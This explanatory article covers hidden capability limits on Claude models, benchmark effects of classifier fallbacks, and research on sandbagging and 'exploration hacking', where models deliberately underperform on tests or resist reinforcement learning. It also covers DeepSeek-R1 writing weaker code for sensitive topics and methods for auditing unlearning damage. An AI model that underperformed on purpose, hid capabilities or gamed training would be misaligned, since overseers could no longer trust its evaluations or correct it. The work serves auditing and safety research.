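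Objections began within hours. Ready (2026) had trained a ranking model for his own small travel app. He could not tell whether such work counted as frontier development, or whether a hidden policy was behind any bad advice he got. Goldman (2026) collected other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

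Anthropic agreed on 10 June to make the restriction visible, but did not remove it. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune. The company revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests about frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

### The argument over silent limits

Anthropic's argument for silence was that attackers learn from visible blocks. An attacker can send hundreds of variations of a request, note which ones get past the classifier and build the next batch from those. If a notice appears whenever a request falls back to Opus 4.8, the attacker knows whether each attempt worked. If the model gives a slightly worse answer without notice, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which is slow and unreliable.

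The second part of the argument concerned ordinary users. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a statement in which the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it has to withstand probing. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, the company said, so it could ship quickly "with very few false positives". Goldman quotes Anthropic's warning that, with the change, users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

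This argument is weaker for AI development than for some other subjects, because people who train large models measure nearly everything. A rival laboratory can see whether Claude's code makes a training run faster, and can try the same task with another company's model. But a laboratory that had never used the unrestricted model would not know how good the answer should have been. Anthropic also chose visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, where it considers the possible harm from misuse very serious. If silent suppression were clearly the stronger defence, one would expect Anthropic to use it in those areas.

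The most practical objection to silent limits is that users can't report false positives they can't see. Even with a good classifier, many flagged requests can be harmless when the requests it is meant to catch are rare. If it flags 0.03% of all traffic and wrongly flags only one harmless request in 10,000, a third of the flagged requests are harmless. When the fallback is visible, those users complain and the developer learns where the classifier goes wrong, but when the limit is silent, they blame the model or themselves for the poor answer.

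A developer could also easily widen a silent limit. If it extended the classifier from pretraining pipelines to all fine-tuning, users would notice at most a vague decline, which they might attribute to a model update. Anthropic disclosed that its limit existed, but an auditor reading the card still could not tell which answers it had affected. A silent limit is the form of sanctioned suppression hardest to tell from learned underperformance, since both produce plausible answers of lower quality with no refusal in the transcript. Auditors could tell the two apart if they had access to a log of every intervention, but users would still need some guarantee about the model they were getting.

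Critics disagreed about how much the reversal settled. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* treats the restriction as legitimate, even if Anthropic's motives were partly competitive, but says that applying it silently was a serious mistake, which the company fixed within 48 hours. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. The visible version is clearly better for auditors, because they don't need a method to detect a deficit they can already see.

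### Two sets of scores from the same weights

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 allow a comparison that was impossible with Claude Opus 4.7. They have identical weights, so Mythos 5 serves as an exact reference checkpoint for Fable 5. Anthropic published scores for both on several tests, along with those of Opus 4.8, the fallback model:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software projects) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
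| SWE-bench Verified (an easier version) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

The safeguards made almost no difference to three of the tests. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 lost 3.7 points, and 20.9% of its trials triggered a safeguard and switched to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. Some triggers are to be expected because the benchmark includes security tasks, but a fifth of the trials is a lot for a general test of computing skill.

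If $p$ is the share of trials that fall back, and fallbacks strike at random, Fable 5's score should be roughly

$$S_{\text{Fable}} \approx (1-p)\,S_{\text{Mythos}} + p\,S_{\text{Opus}}$$

For Terminal-Bench this gives $0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 = 86.9$, which is 2.6 points above the real score. The extra loss could mean that the flagged tasks were unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or that a model does worse when it takes over another model's half-finished work. It could also be chance, since the test has only 89 tasks with five attempts at each. Scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on just the flagged tasks would help decide between these explanations.

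The formula also shows that a safeguard can fire often and still lower the score only slightly. Opus 4.8 is only 5.3 points behind Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench, so substituting it in a fifth of the trials should lower the score by about one point. On SWE-bench Pro, where the gap is 11.1 points, the same fallback rate would lower the score by more than two points. An auditor therefore needs the fallback rate as well as the score.

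Outside evaluators had no access to Mythos 5, so they had to work from Fable 5 alone. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how they dealt with the safeguards. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On its overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% by the first method and 74.92% by the second. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. This drop, which barely shows in the overall index, suggests that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the GPQA Diamond questions in Fable 5's place.

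Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that the safeguards intervened on about 35% of them. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work, closer to the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 scored on its own. When evaluators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 was recorded in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Anyone who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work, even though the fallback was officially visible.

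Fallbacks also complicate tests of a model's conduct. Anthropic ran most of its behavioural audit, in which one AI model probes another in simulated scenarios, on Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards. It then ran a smaller version on Fable 5 with the safeguards on, with about 440 investigations that tried to get the model to assist with misuse. Fable 5 appeared harder to misuse than Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the transcripts. The result is therefore evidence about a system of two models and a classifier, and much weaker evidence about how the Fable 5 weights behave.

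In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5.1 in about 720 investigations and found that fallbacks made some scores slightly worse. The model that took over was less capable of doing harm but also somewhat less well behaved. Substituting a weaker model can change the system's behavior as well as its capability, so a declared scope that covers only capability would be incomplete.

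### How the biology block changed

A developer can change the scope of the suppression at any time by changing a classifier, without touching the weights. For example, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would stop many harmless requests. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier.

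Harmful and useful work in biology can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic therefore sorts requests into clearly harmful, dual-use and benign, and also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very probably benign but close to the boundary. At launch, the margin covered nearly all of biology.

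Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that harmful and dual-use research would still generally trigger the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update of 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

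An evaluator who tested Fable 5 on biology in July and again in late August would have measured a large improvement, even though the model's weights had not changed. The limits on cyber work also changed. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported their return on 1 July. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind recent US export controls "in over 99% of cases". In September, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, but kept a wider safety margin around other cyber work because the model was more capable.

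A score for a system like this is hard to interpret without the date, the classifier version and the fallback model's name. On 9 June, a flagged question about training infrastructure got a secretly weakened answer from Fable 5. After the reversal, such a question went openly to Opus 4.8. When Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 in September, it went to Opus 5.

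## How models come to underperform without being asked

A model can also score below its capability when no developer has decided that it should. It may read something during the test that gives it a reason to do badly, it may have avoided learning a skill during training, or training for another purpose may have lowered its performance as a side effect. In most of the experiments on these explanations, researchers supplied the motive or trained the behaviour in. Only a few observations come from released models doing fairly ordinary work.

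### Reading that a high score has a cost

In the simplest case, a model reads in its instructions or in a file that a high score will have bad consequences for it, and reasons that it should fail. Its weights don't change. Training contributes only the tendency to react to such a warning, and the text triggers that tendency.

Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, tested how strong the warning has to be. The models worked in a simulated file system with a set of questions and a document about the test. The control document warned that low scores would trigger unlearning, which gave the model a reason to do well. A second version warned that accuracy above 50% would trigger unlearning. For the third version, another AI model rewrote the warning up to ten times to make it as effective as possible, checking the target model's accuracy after each attempt.

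| Model | Test | Low scores punished | High scores punished | Optimised warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Arithmetic | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | MMLU, science subjects | 80.3% | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU, science subjects | 81.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
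| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU, science subjects | 73.5% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The plain warning made almost no difference. The optimised warnings worked, but they don't resemble anything a real evaluator would write, with invented technical reports about "irreversible specialization" and testimonials from supposed copies of the model that had lost nearly all their language. The arithmetic questions were multiple choice, so GPT-4o-mini would have scored higher than 4% by guessing. It must have been able to work out most of the answers it avoided.

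Models had more trouble failing on purpose when the questions were harder. In arithmetic, a model whose written reasoning contained a plan to underperform nearly always gave a wrong answer. But on 78% of the MMLU questions it could normally answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote such a plan and then submitted the right answer. In one case it wrote that it would choose $25,300 to protect itself, but chose the correct answer, $23,000. An auditor who counts stated plans to underperform will therefore overestimate how many points a model has lost.

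The optimised text may amount to an instruction to fail, which the models simply obeyed. Chaudhary tried to rule this out by replacing the reasoning behind 2,419 deliberately wrong answers with the model's reasoning from the control condition. In 99.3% of cases, the original reasoning had referred to the test or its consequences, and the replacement restored the right answer. But the control reasoning had already led to the right answer once, so we would expect it to do so again. The result is good evidence that the final answer depends on the written reasoning, but much weaker evidence that self-preservation, rather than obedience, produced that reasoning.

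These three models date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently. Newer models are certainly better at controlling how well they perform. According to Taylor and colleagues, van der Weij and colleagues had already shown in experiments that models can adjust their performance to resemble that of a weaker system.

### Avoiding what training would reward

A model could also underperform during training, and so keep a skill from developing or from appearing in its behavior. This is possible in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training examples. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the better ones more likely in future. The procedure can't reinforce an action the model never tries.

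The arithmetic of a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes the weakness clear. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, and attempt $i$ receives an "advantage" that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for the attempt, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. If one of eight attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so training pushes the model firmly towards the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the task.

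*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically altering its exploration, meaning the range of actions it tries, to influence the result of training. The formal definition requires that the model almost never produces the attempts the developer hopes for on some part of the training tasks, and that it is able to produce them. The paper suggests judging this ability by whether a similar prompt or a small change to the weights brings those attempts out, but offers these checks only as possible heuristics.

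Developers use reinforcement learning in audits to find the upper limit of a model's dangerous capability. If the model's reward stays flat after hundreds of training steps, the developer may conclude that it has no such capability. A model hiding the capability could be subtler and improve a little before leveling off, which is also what happens when a model reaches its real limit.

To test whether a model could resist training in this way, Jang and colleagues built model organisms from Qwen3-14B, an open model. They first rewarded the model for correctly formatted but poorly performing answers on KernelBench, a programming test. They then rewarded good performance and checked whether the model recovered. A version that had only been told to underperform returned to normal within 100 training steps, while the trained version was still well below normal after more than 500.

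Whether reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy depended more on the model's strategy than on how consistently the model followed it. On the biology questions from WMDP, one version tried to pick a wrong answer and another tried to pick the shortest. The first followed its strategy about 95% of the time, but training still raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. The second followed its strategy only 80% of the time and did not improve. Jang and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO compares rewards within a group of attempts at the same question. If every attempt selects the same option, all of them earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing to compare. A model that tries to pick wrong answers at random will sometimes pick the right one, and training can reinforce that choice.

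For the same reason, reinforcement learning was harder for models to resist on programming tasks with many small checks than on multiple-choice questions. Different attempts pass different checks, so rewards vary even when all the attempts are poor. A developer who wants reinforcement learning to reveal a model's ability should therefore prefer tests that give partial credit.

Other versions underperformed only when the input contained signs of a test. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the sign was a line of code that loads Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. Jang and colleagues had a much larger model write examples of deliberate underperformance and trained Qwen3-14B to imitate them. The resulting model passed about 65% of the checks without the line, like the original, and about 20% with it. Its code still ran without errors but contained logical mistakes.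 The model resisted reinforcement learning after 180 steps of this training, but not after 40.

The oddest result came from a version with a search tool. When a tag marked a biology question as part of an evaluation, the model had learned to search for uselessly broad terms, such as "biology studies" instead of a virus's name. Jang and colleagues then rewarded it for correct answers and for using the tool. It searched more often, as intended, but its accuracy fell on tagged questions and improved on untagged ones. To an outside observer, the model would seem to be trying but lacking the knowledge.

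These experiments show that reinforcement learning can fail to bring out a capability that a model still has. They are weaker evidence about what models will do on their own, because the researchers chose the strategies and trained the models to use them. Jang and colleagues also used a single model family and one implementation of GRPO, and a stronger training procedure might have overcome the resistance.

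### What leading models do when they learn about their training

Jang and colleagues also tested whether leading models would reason this way without special training. They told each model that it was undergoing reinforcement learning and that showing high capability would lead to shutdown or retraining, then asked it questions on biology and virology. The fullest version of the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a method for underperforming. It lowered accuracy by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As in Chaudhary's experiment, much of this drop may be obedience, since the prompt already contained most of the plan.

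The shortest prompt left the models to work out the implications of training for themselves, and hardly any reasoned about avoiding training. Most answered honestly, some refused, and others knowingly gave wrong answers because they considered the correct ones dangerous. These wrong answers are more relevant to ordinary audits than the exploration hacking the experiment was designed to detect. Unlike a refusal, a wrong answer on a virology test looks like ignorance unless the auditor can read the model's reasoning.

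In a more realistic version, 12 models received a neutral prompt and found the information in files while working on virology questions. Another AI model read their reasoning and classified 17.9% of the trials as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% when they contained the most. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about resisting training but seldom act on it, since many considered the consequences and then answered normally. Still, 17.9% is a high rate for behaviour that they describe as not occurring spontaneously. The best defence of their description is that the files were planted and contained details of the models' own training, which files in a normal test would have no reason to include. The rate also depends on how the judging model interpreted motives, and it can be hard to tell whether a model was avoiding an update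 to its weights or withholding dangerous information.

### Side effects of training for something else

A model can underperform without reasoning about tests. Taylor and colleagues suspect quiet underperformance in models trained against refusals, and this could arise from the way a developer makes a helpful-only model. If the developer penalises replies that contain phrases such as "I can't help with that", the model can avoid the penalty either by helping properly or by giving a vague or incomplete answer. A grader that checks only for refusals gives both replies the same reward, and earlier safety training may make the weak answer more likely.

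Shallow unlearning could have a similar effect if the habit of answering poorly extends to questions outside the forget set. Taylor and colleagues cite related work to support both possibilities but did not test either. They acknowledge that accidental cases might be easier to detect than the models in their auditing game.

The most specific public evidence of a side effect in a released model concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike describes testing the model on 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location, to the system prompt. Without these details, 19% of the model's programs had security vulnerabilities. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2%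 did. The difference is about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50% because it measures the change relative to the baseline.

CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of details and sent each task five times, so each combination produced 250 programs. If the baseline also rests on 250 programs, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly 3% of comparisons, or a few of the 120. The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence. The pattern across topics is more convincing, because mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly less secure code, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed an even stronger effect. Another AI model judged the code's security and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 programs. Its mistakes could explain the difference only if they were more common for the politically sensitive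 prompts.

In a separate test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working site with a password system but no check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws, while a similar request for a football fan club produced much milder ones. This suggests that R1 could have written more secure code for the Uyghur site. CrowdStrike ran the tests on the raw weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the difference.

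R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In some of these cases, it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of the code, and then replied only that it couldn't assist. An auditor who reads the reasoning can see that R1 has the ability to do the task.

CrowdStrike wrote that it did not have enough information to determine why R1 wrote insecure code, and considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do so. It suggested "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to comply, the model may have come to associate certain names with something bad, and that association may have affected its code. The insecure code would then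 be an unintended side effect of a deliberate restriction on political content. Testing this explanation would require DeepSeek's training records or an attempt to reproduce the effect by training a similar model.

### Signs of holding back in Claude Mythos 5

Developers can search for underperformance in the tests they already run on a new model. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5 in June 2026, using 2,440 transcripts: 240 from tests of AI research, 500 from cybersecurity tasks and 1,700 from biology tests of the helpful-only version. Claude Mythos Preview scored each transcript from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and the other for anything else that seemed concerning. A researcher read every transcript that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second.

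Six of the nine that qualified showed the helpful-only model considering a refusal and then deciding to make a proper effort. In another, a model declined to make its program look faster by storing answers in advance, because it considered this cheating on the benchmark. This may have lowered its score, but it is a poor example of underperformance, since the higher score would have been misleading.

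In the two cases where the model hesitated, the task was to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade DNA suppliers' screening. The model reasoned that it should not make the evasion too effective. Anthropic pointed out that better evasion makes the fragments harder to assemble, and that models often accept weaker evasion just to complete the task. The answers may therefore have been no worse than usual.

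Anthropic gave several reasons to think such hesitation had little effect on its risk assessment. The model generally helped even after expressing concern, and its work did not seem materially worse. It also tended to point out the weaknesses of its answers, so an expert working with it would probably notice any hesitation and work around it. Some of the most important biology tests also used harmless tasks, where the model would have no moral reason to hold back.

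The last reason is the strongest because it doesn't depend on inferring the model's intentions from its transcripts. The first is weaker because it relies on cases in which the model wrote down its hesitation. If a model held back without mentioning it, the grader could easily have given it a low score, and nobody would have read the transcript. Anthropic itself called the review "lightweight".

In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise on a smaller scale for Mythos 5.1. It sampled 500 biology transcripts from the helpful-only version and 300 cybersecurity transcripts from the normal one, and none scored above 1 for sandbagging. The only transcript that stood out as strange had broken down into gibberish. These results are evidence against frequent sandbagging, but the samples were too small to reliably catch rare cases. If the helpful-only model had still held back in two of every 1,700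 biology transcripts, a random sample of 500 would have missed them all about 55% of the time. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and reviews that rely on that reasoning become less informative as models get better at this.

Newer models also seem to recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses the figures for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activations into text, and had another model judge whether awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. It found such influence in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A model needs to recognise a test in order to sandbag on it selectively, but the choice could just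 as well have been to behave better. As cheema complains, the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Models have so far underperformed on purpose to avoid a penalty in settings where researchers wrote the penalty into a prompt or planted it in a file. Sustained resistance to reinforcement learning has appeared only in models that researchers trained to resist, and nobody has directly tested the idea that shallow unlearning leads to hidden underperformance. The insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 and the hesitation in Mythos 5 are less artificial, because nobody had told either model to do badly or given it a reason to avoid a high score. When a released model has an unexplained deficit, a side effect of training is therefore a better first hypothesis than deliberate underperformance.

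## Checking that a suppression stays in scope

Whether a suppression has caused collateral damage depends on its declared scope, so an auditor can check for damage only if that scope is specific enough that a model could fail the check.

### Writing a scope that a test can fail

A testable declared scope names the target tasks, the expected drop on them, the neighbouring tasks that the suppression must not damage, and a tolerance, meaning the largest loss on those neighbours that the developer will accept. For exploit writing, with invented numbers, it might look like this:

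| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Target tasks | Turning a known memory flaw into a working attack, on 400 listed tasks |
| Expected drop | From 70% to 10% or less |
| Protected neighbours | Finding flaws in source code, writing patches, debugging C programs, explaining published security warnings |
| Tolerance | At most 2 points below the reference checkpoint on each neighbour |

An auditor can use the first two parts to detect a suppression that is too weak, and the other two to detect one that is too broad. The scope should also specify the test conditions, including how the software scores an answer. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text on a mathematics test, and the score for the same text rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

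Harmful and harmless tasks rely on much of the same knowledge, so it is hard to define what a suppression should cover. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that a model may rebuild a removed skill by combining harmless facts it has kept. A list of tasks therefore defines the scope better than a list of removed documents, because removing documents may leave the model able to do the dangerous task, or unable to do a harmless task that depended on them.

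Some tasks will fall between the target and its protected neighbours, such as penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own network. The developer can put these tasks in a third group, where it accepts some loss of capability but still has to measure it. Anthropic's "safety margin" of probably harmless biology requests is such a group.

### Testing in rings

The auditor can then test the model on the target, followed by less and less related subjects. Su, Shah and Le (2026) did this in *PreUnlearn* with Wikipedia passages sorted into ten topics. They drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each and ran a separate unlearning for each set, using two open models and three methods. After each run, they tested the model on the forget set, other passages about the same topic, and passages about the other nine topics.

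They measured damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is hesitating between at each step, so a higher figure means worse prediction. Their collateral damage ratio compares the damage on an evaluation set $e$ with the damage on the forget set $f$:

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

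A ratio of 0 means that the evaluation set was unharmed, and a ratio of 1 means that it suffered as much as the target. Dividing by the damage to the forget set makes strong and weak suppressions comparable. When Su and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose on average to 4.97 times its old value on the forget set, 3.49 times on the same topic and 2.31 times on distant topics. Putting these averages into the formula gives

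$$\frac{\ln 3.49}{\ln 4.97} = \frac{1.250}{1.603} \approx 0.78 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln 2.31}{\ln 4.97} = \frac{0.837}{1.603} \approx 0.52$$

| Ring | Perplexity after unlearning | Collateral damage ratio | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times the original | 1 | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 3.49 times | 0.78 | 3.6 points |
| Distant topics | 2.31 times | 0.52 | 2.9 points |

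By this measure, subjects unrelated to the target took half as much damage as the target. But the measure is a ratio of two averages, which isn't the same as the average of the ratios for individual forget sets. Some passages took far more damage than these figures suggest.

The last column comes from multiple-choice questions about the same passages, on which the original model scored about 60%. The losses look much smaller there, and they are also smaller relative to the target's 9.3 points, at 3.6 points (39%) and 2.9 points (31%). Perplexity is calculated over every token, so it also reflects the damage gradient ascent does to grammar and style. Accuracy changes only when the model prefers a different option, so a model that is less sure overall can still choose correctly. An auditor should use the measure in which the developer stated the tolerance, because a rise in perplexity can't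 be converted into accuracy points.

Gradient ascent is also the harshest of the three methods. On the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity on the forget set to 12.85 times the original. The other two methods, one of them NPO, never raised it above 1.65 times the original on either model. Average damage fell from each ring to the next in all six combinations of model and method.

An auditor can choose which neighbours to test by how close they are to the forget set inside the model. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) showed that when a simple linear model unlearns one example by gradient ascent, the extra error on another example is proportional to the square of its similarity to the deleted one. An example with a similarity of 0.8 therefore has 16 times as much extra error as one with 0.2. They found the same pattern in experiments on image classifiers, and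 Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report it for language models in *What Should LLMs Forget*.

Dolgova and Stich also proved, again in a simplified setting, that extra training on the retain set can restore performance on the retained examples without restoring it on new examples close to the forget set. A developer who tests only on its own retain set may therefore miss the damage, so the auditor needs new questions about the same subjects.

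Comparing the suppressed model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted data separates the loss due to the missing data from the damage done by the removal method. A model that has never read about viruses will probably be somewhat worse at immunology, so the method causes only the loss beyond that. Retraining a large model for an audit is rarely affordable, so the practical comparison is with the reference checkpoint. That comparison counts both kinds of loss together, and the developer has to allow for this when setting the tolerance.

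The same method can stay in scope on one model but not on another. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text but varied how far each one separated biology from other subjects internally. They then unlearned biology from all six, using three methods. Under two of the methods, including RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on unrelated subjects as the least separated one for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, the least separated model lost only 1.3 times as much as the most separated ones. The models lost more performance on medicine, chemistry and earth science than on unrelated subjects, partly because no method had trained on those three to protect them. These models had only 254 million parameters, and the differences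 in training may have changed more than the separation. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a result for one model holds for its successor.

An auditor may be able to predict which subjects will be worst hit before the unlearning is done. Su and colleagues trained three simple predictors on features of the two sets of text, such as how far apart their average meanings are. On a topic excluded from the training data, the best predictor explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in the damage ratio, depending on the model and method. That is accurate enough to decide which subjects to focus on when test questions are limited, but not to replace the test.

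### Damage that fixed benchmarks miss

Developers usually check for collateral damage with a standard benchmark such as MMLU, but the average MMLU score obscured the damage that RMU did to performance on virology. If a subject makes up 2% of the questions and the model's score on it falls by 40 points, the overall score falls by only 0.8 points. Multiple-choice questions can also miss damage, since a model may pick the right option even if it can no longer write a sensible paragraph on the subject.

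Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for what the benchmarks miss. They call a prompt a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set doesn't contain the answer.

The fourth condition excludes intended forgetting from the count. Ko and colleagues built one set of questions by taking keywords from the forget set and having a language model write harmless questions around them. They built a second set with reinforcement learning, in which a language model wrote questions, the unlearned model answered them, and a third model judged the answers. The question writer received the highest reward, 10, when a valid question produced gibberish, less when the answer was better, and nothing when the question was invalid.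 It also received a bonus for variety, to keep it from repeating one successful approach. Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that had scored 10, then removed invalid questions, near-duplicates and any question that could be answered from the forget set.

The table gives the share of questions whose answers got the lowest quality score, 1 out of 10. GAKL is gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set.

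| Method | MMLU before and after | Keyword questions failed | Searched questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5%, 57.4% | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 |
| GAKL | 53.5%, 51.6% | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 |
| LLMU | 53.5%, 51.2% | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 |
| NPO with retain training | 53.5%, 53.6% | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 |

After RMU, the model could not coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine, although its MMLU score had fallen by only about one point.

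Ko and colleagues selected those questions because the model had already failed them, so the 98.7% shows that the search works but doesn't measure how often users would encounter such failures. The 75.2% is more informative because nobody chose the keyword questions for their results, and the original model never got the lowest score on any of them. But these questions all contain words from harmful texts, so the 75.2% isn't a failure rate for ordinary use either.

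An auditor who uses such a search should also run it in reverse, looking for questions that the suppressed model answers well and the reference checkpoint doesn't. Any two versions of a model differ somewhere, and a thorough search will find some of those differences. It would be much stronger evidence of damage if the auditor found many more questions that only the reference checkpoint answers well than questions that only the suppressed model does.

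Ko and colleagues found the holes difficult to repair. When they trained an unlearned model on the holes they had found, its answers improved, but it also began to give harmful answers again, to 10% of the test prompts with one training objective and 90% with another. They also tried adding the holes to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. They did this three times, and each time the model failed 87% to 95% of the questions produced by a new search. Evidence that a developer has closed the known holes is therefore weak evidence that no others remain, and the auditor should search again after every change to the weights.

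### When some damage is unavoidable

A developer can't always promise zero loss. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, proved when a single small update to the weights must harm the retain set. Let $g_f$ be the direction in which a change to the weights raises the loss (the prediction error) on the forget set fastest, and let $g_r$ be the same for the retain set. The developer wants an update $\Delta w$, of length at most $R$, that meets two conditions:

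$$g_f\cdot\Delta w \ge Q \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_r\cdot\Delta w \le 0$$

The first requires the loss on the forget set to rise by at least $Q$, and the second forbids any rise on the retain set. No update can do both exactly when

$$g_r\cdot g_f > \sqrt{\|g_r\|^2\|g_f\|^2 - \frac{Q^2\|g_r\|^2}{R^2}}$$

The condition depends on the angle between $g_f$ and $g_r$ and on $q = Q/(R\|g_f\|)$, the forgetting that the developer demands as a share of the most that one step could achieve. Collateral forgetting is unavoidable when the angle is smaller than $\arcsin q$. This limit is 30 degrees if the developer demands half of the possible forgetting and about 64 degrees if it demands 90%. If the two sets are identical, the angle is zero and any forgetting does harm.

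The theorem covers one small step and treats the loss as linear over it. It doesn't prove that a long series of steps must end in damage, because the angle changes along the way. It also uses the average over the retain set, so one protected subject can get worse while the average holds steady. A developer could instead measure the angle for each protected neighbour. If that angle is very small, as it may be between writing an exploit and writing the test that proves a bug is real, a tolerance of zero isn't credible, and that neighbour belongs in the group where the developer accepts a loss.

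### Comparing with the reference checkpoint

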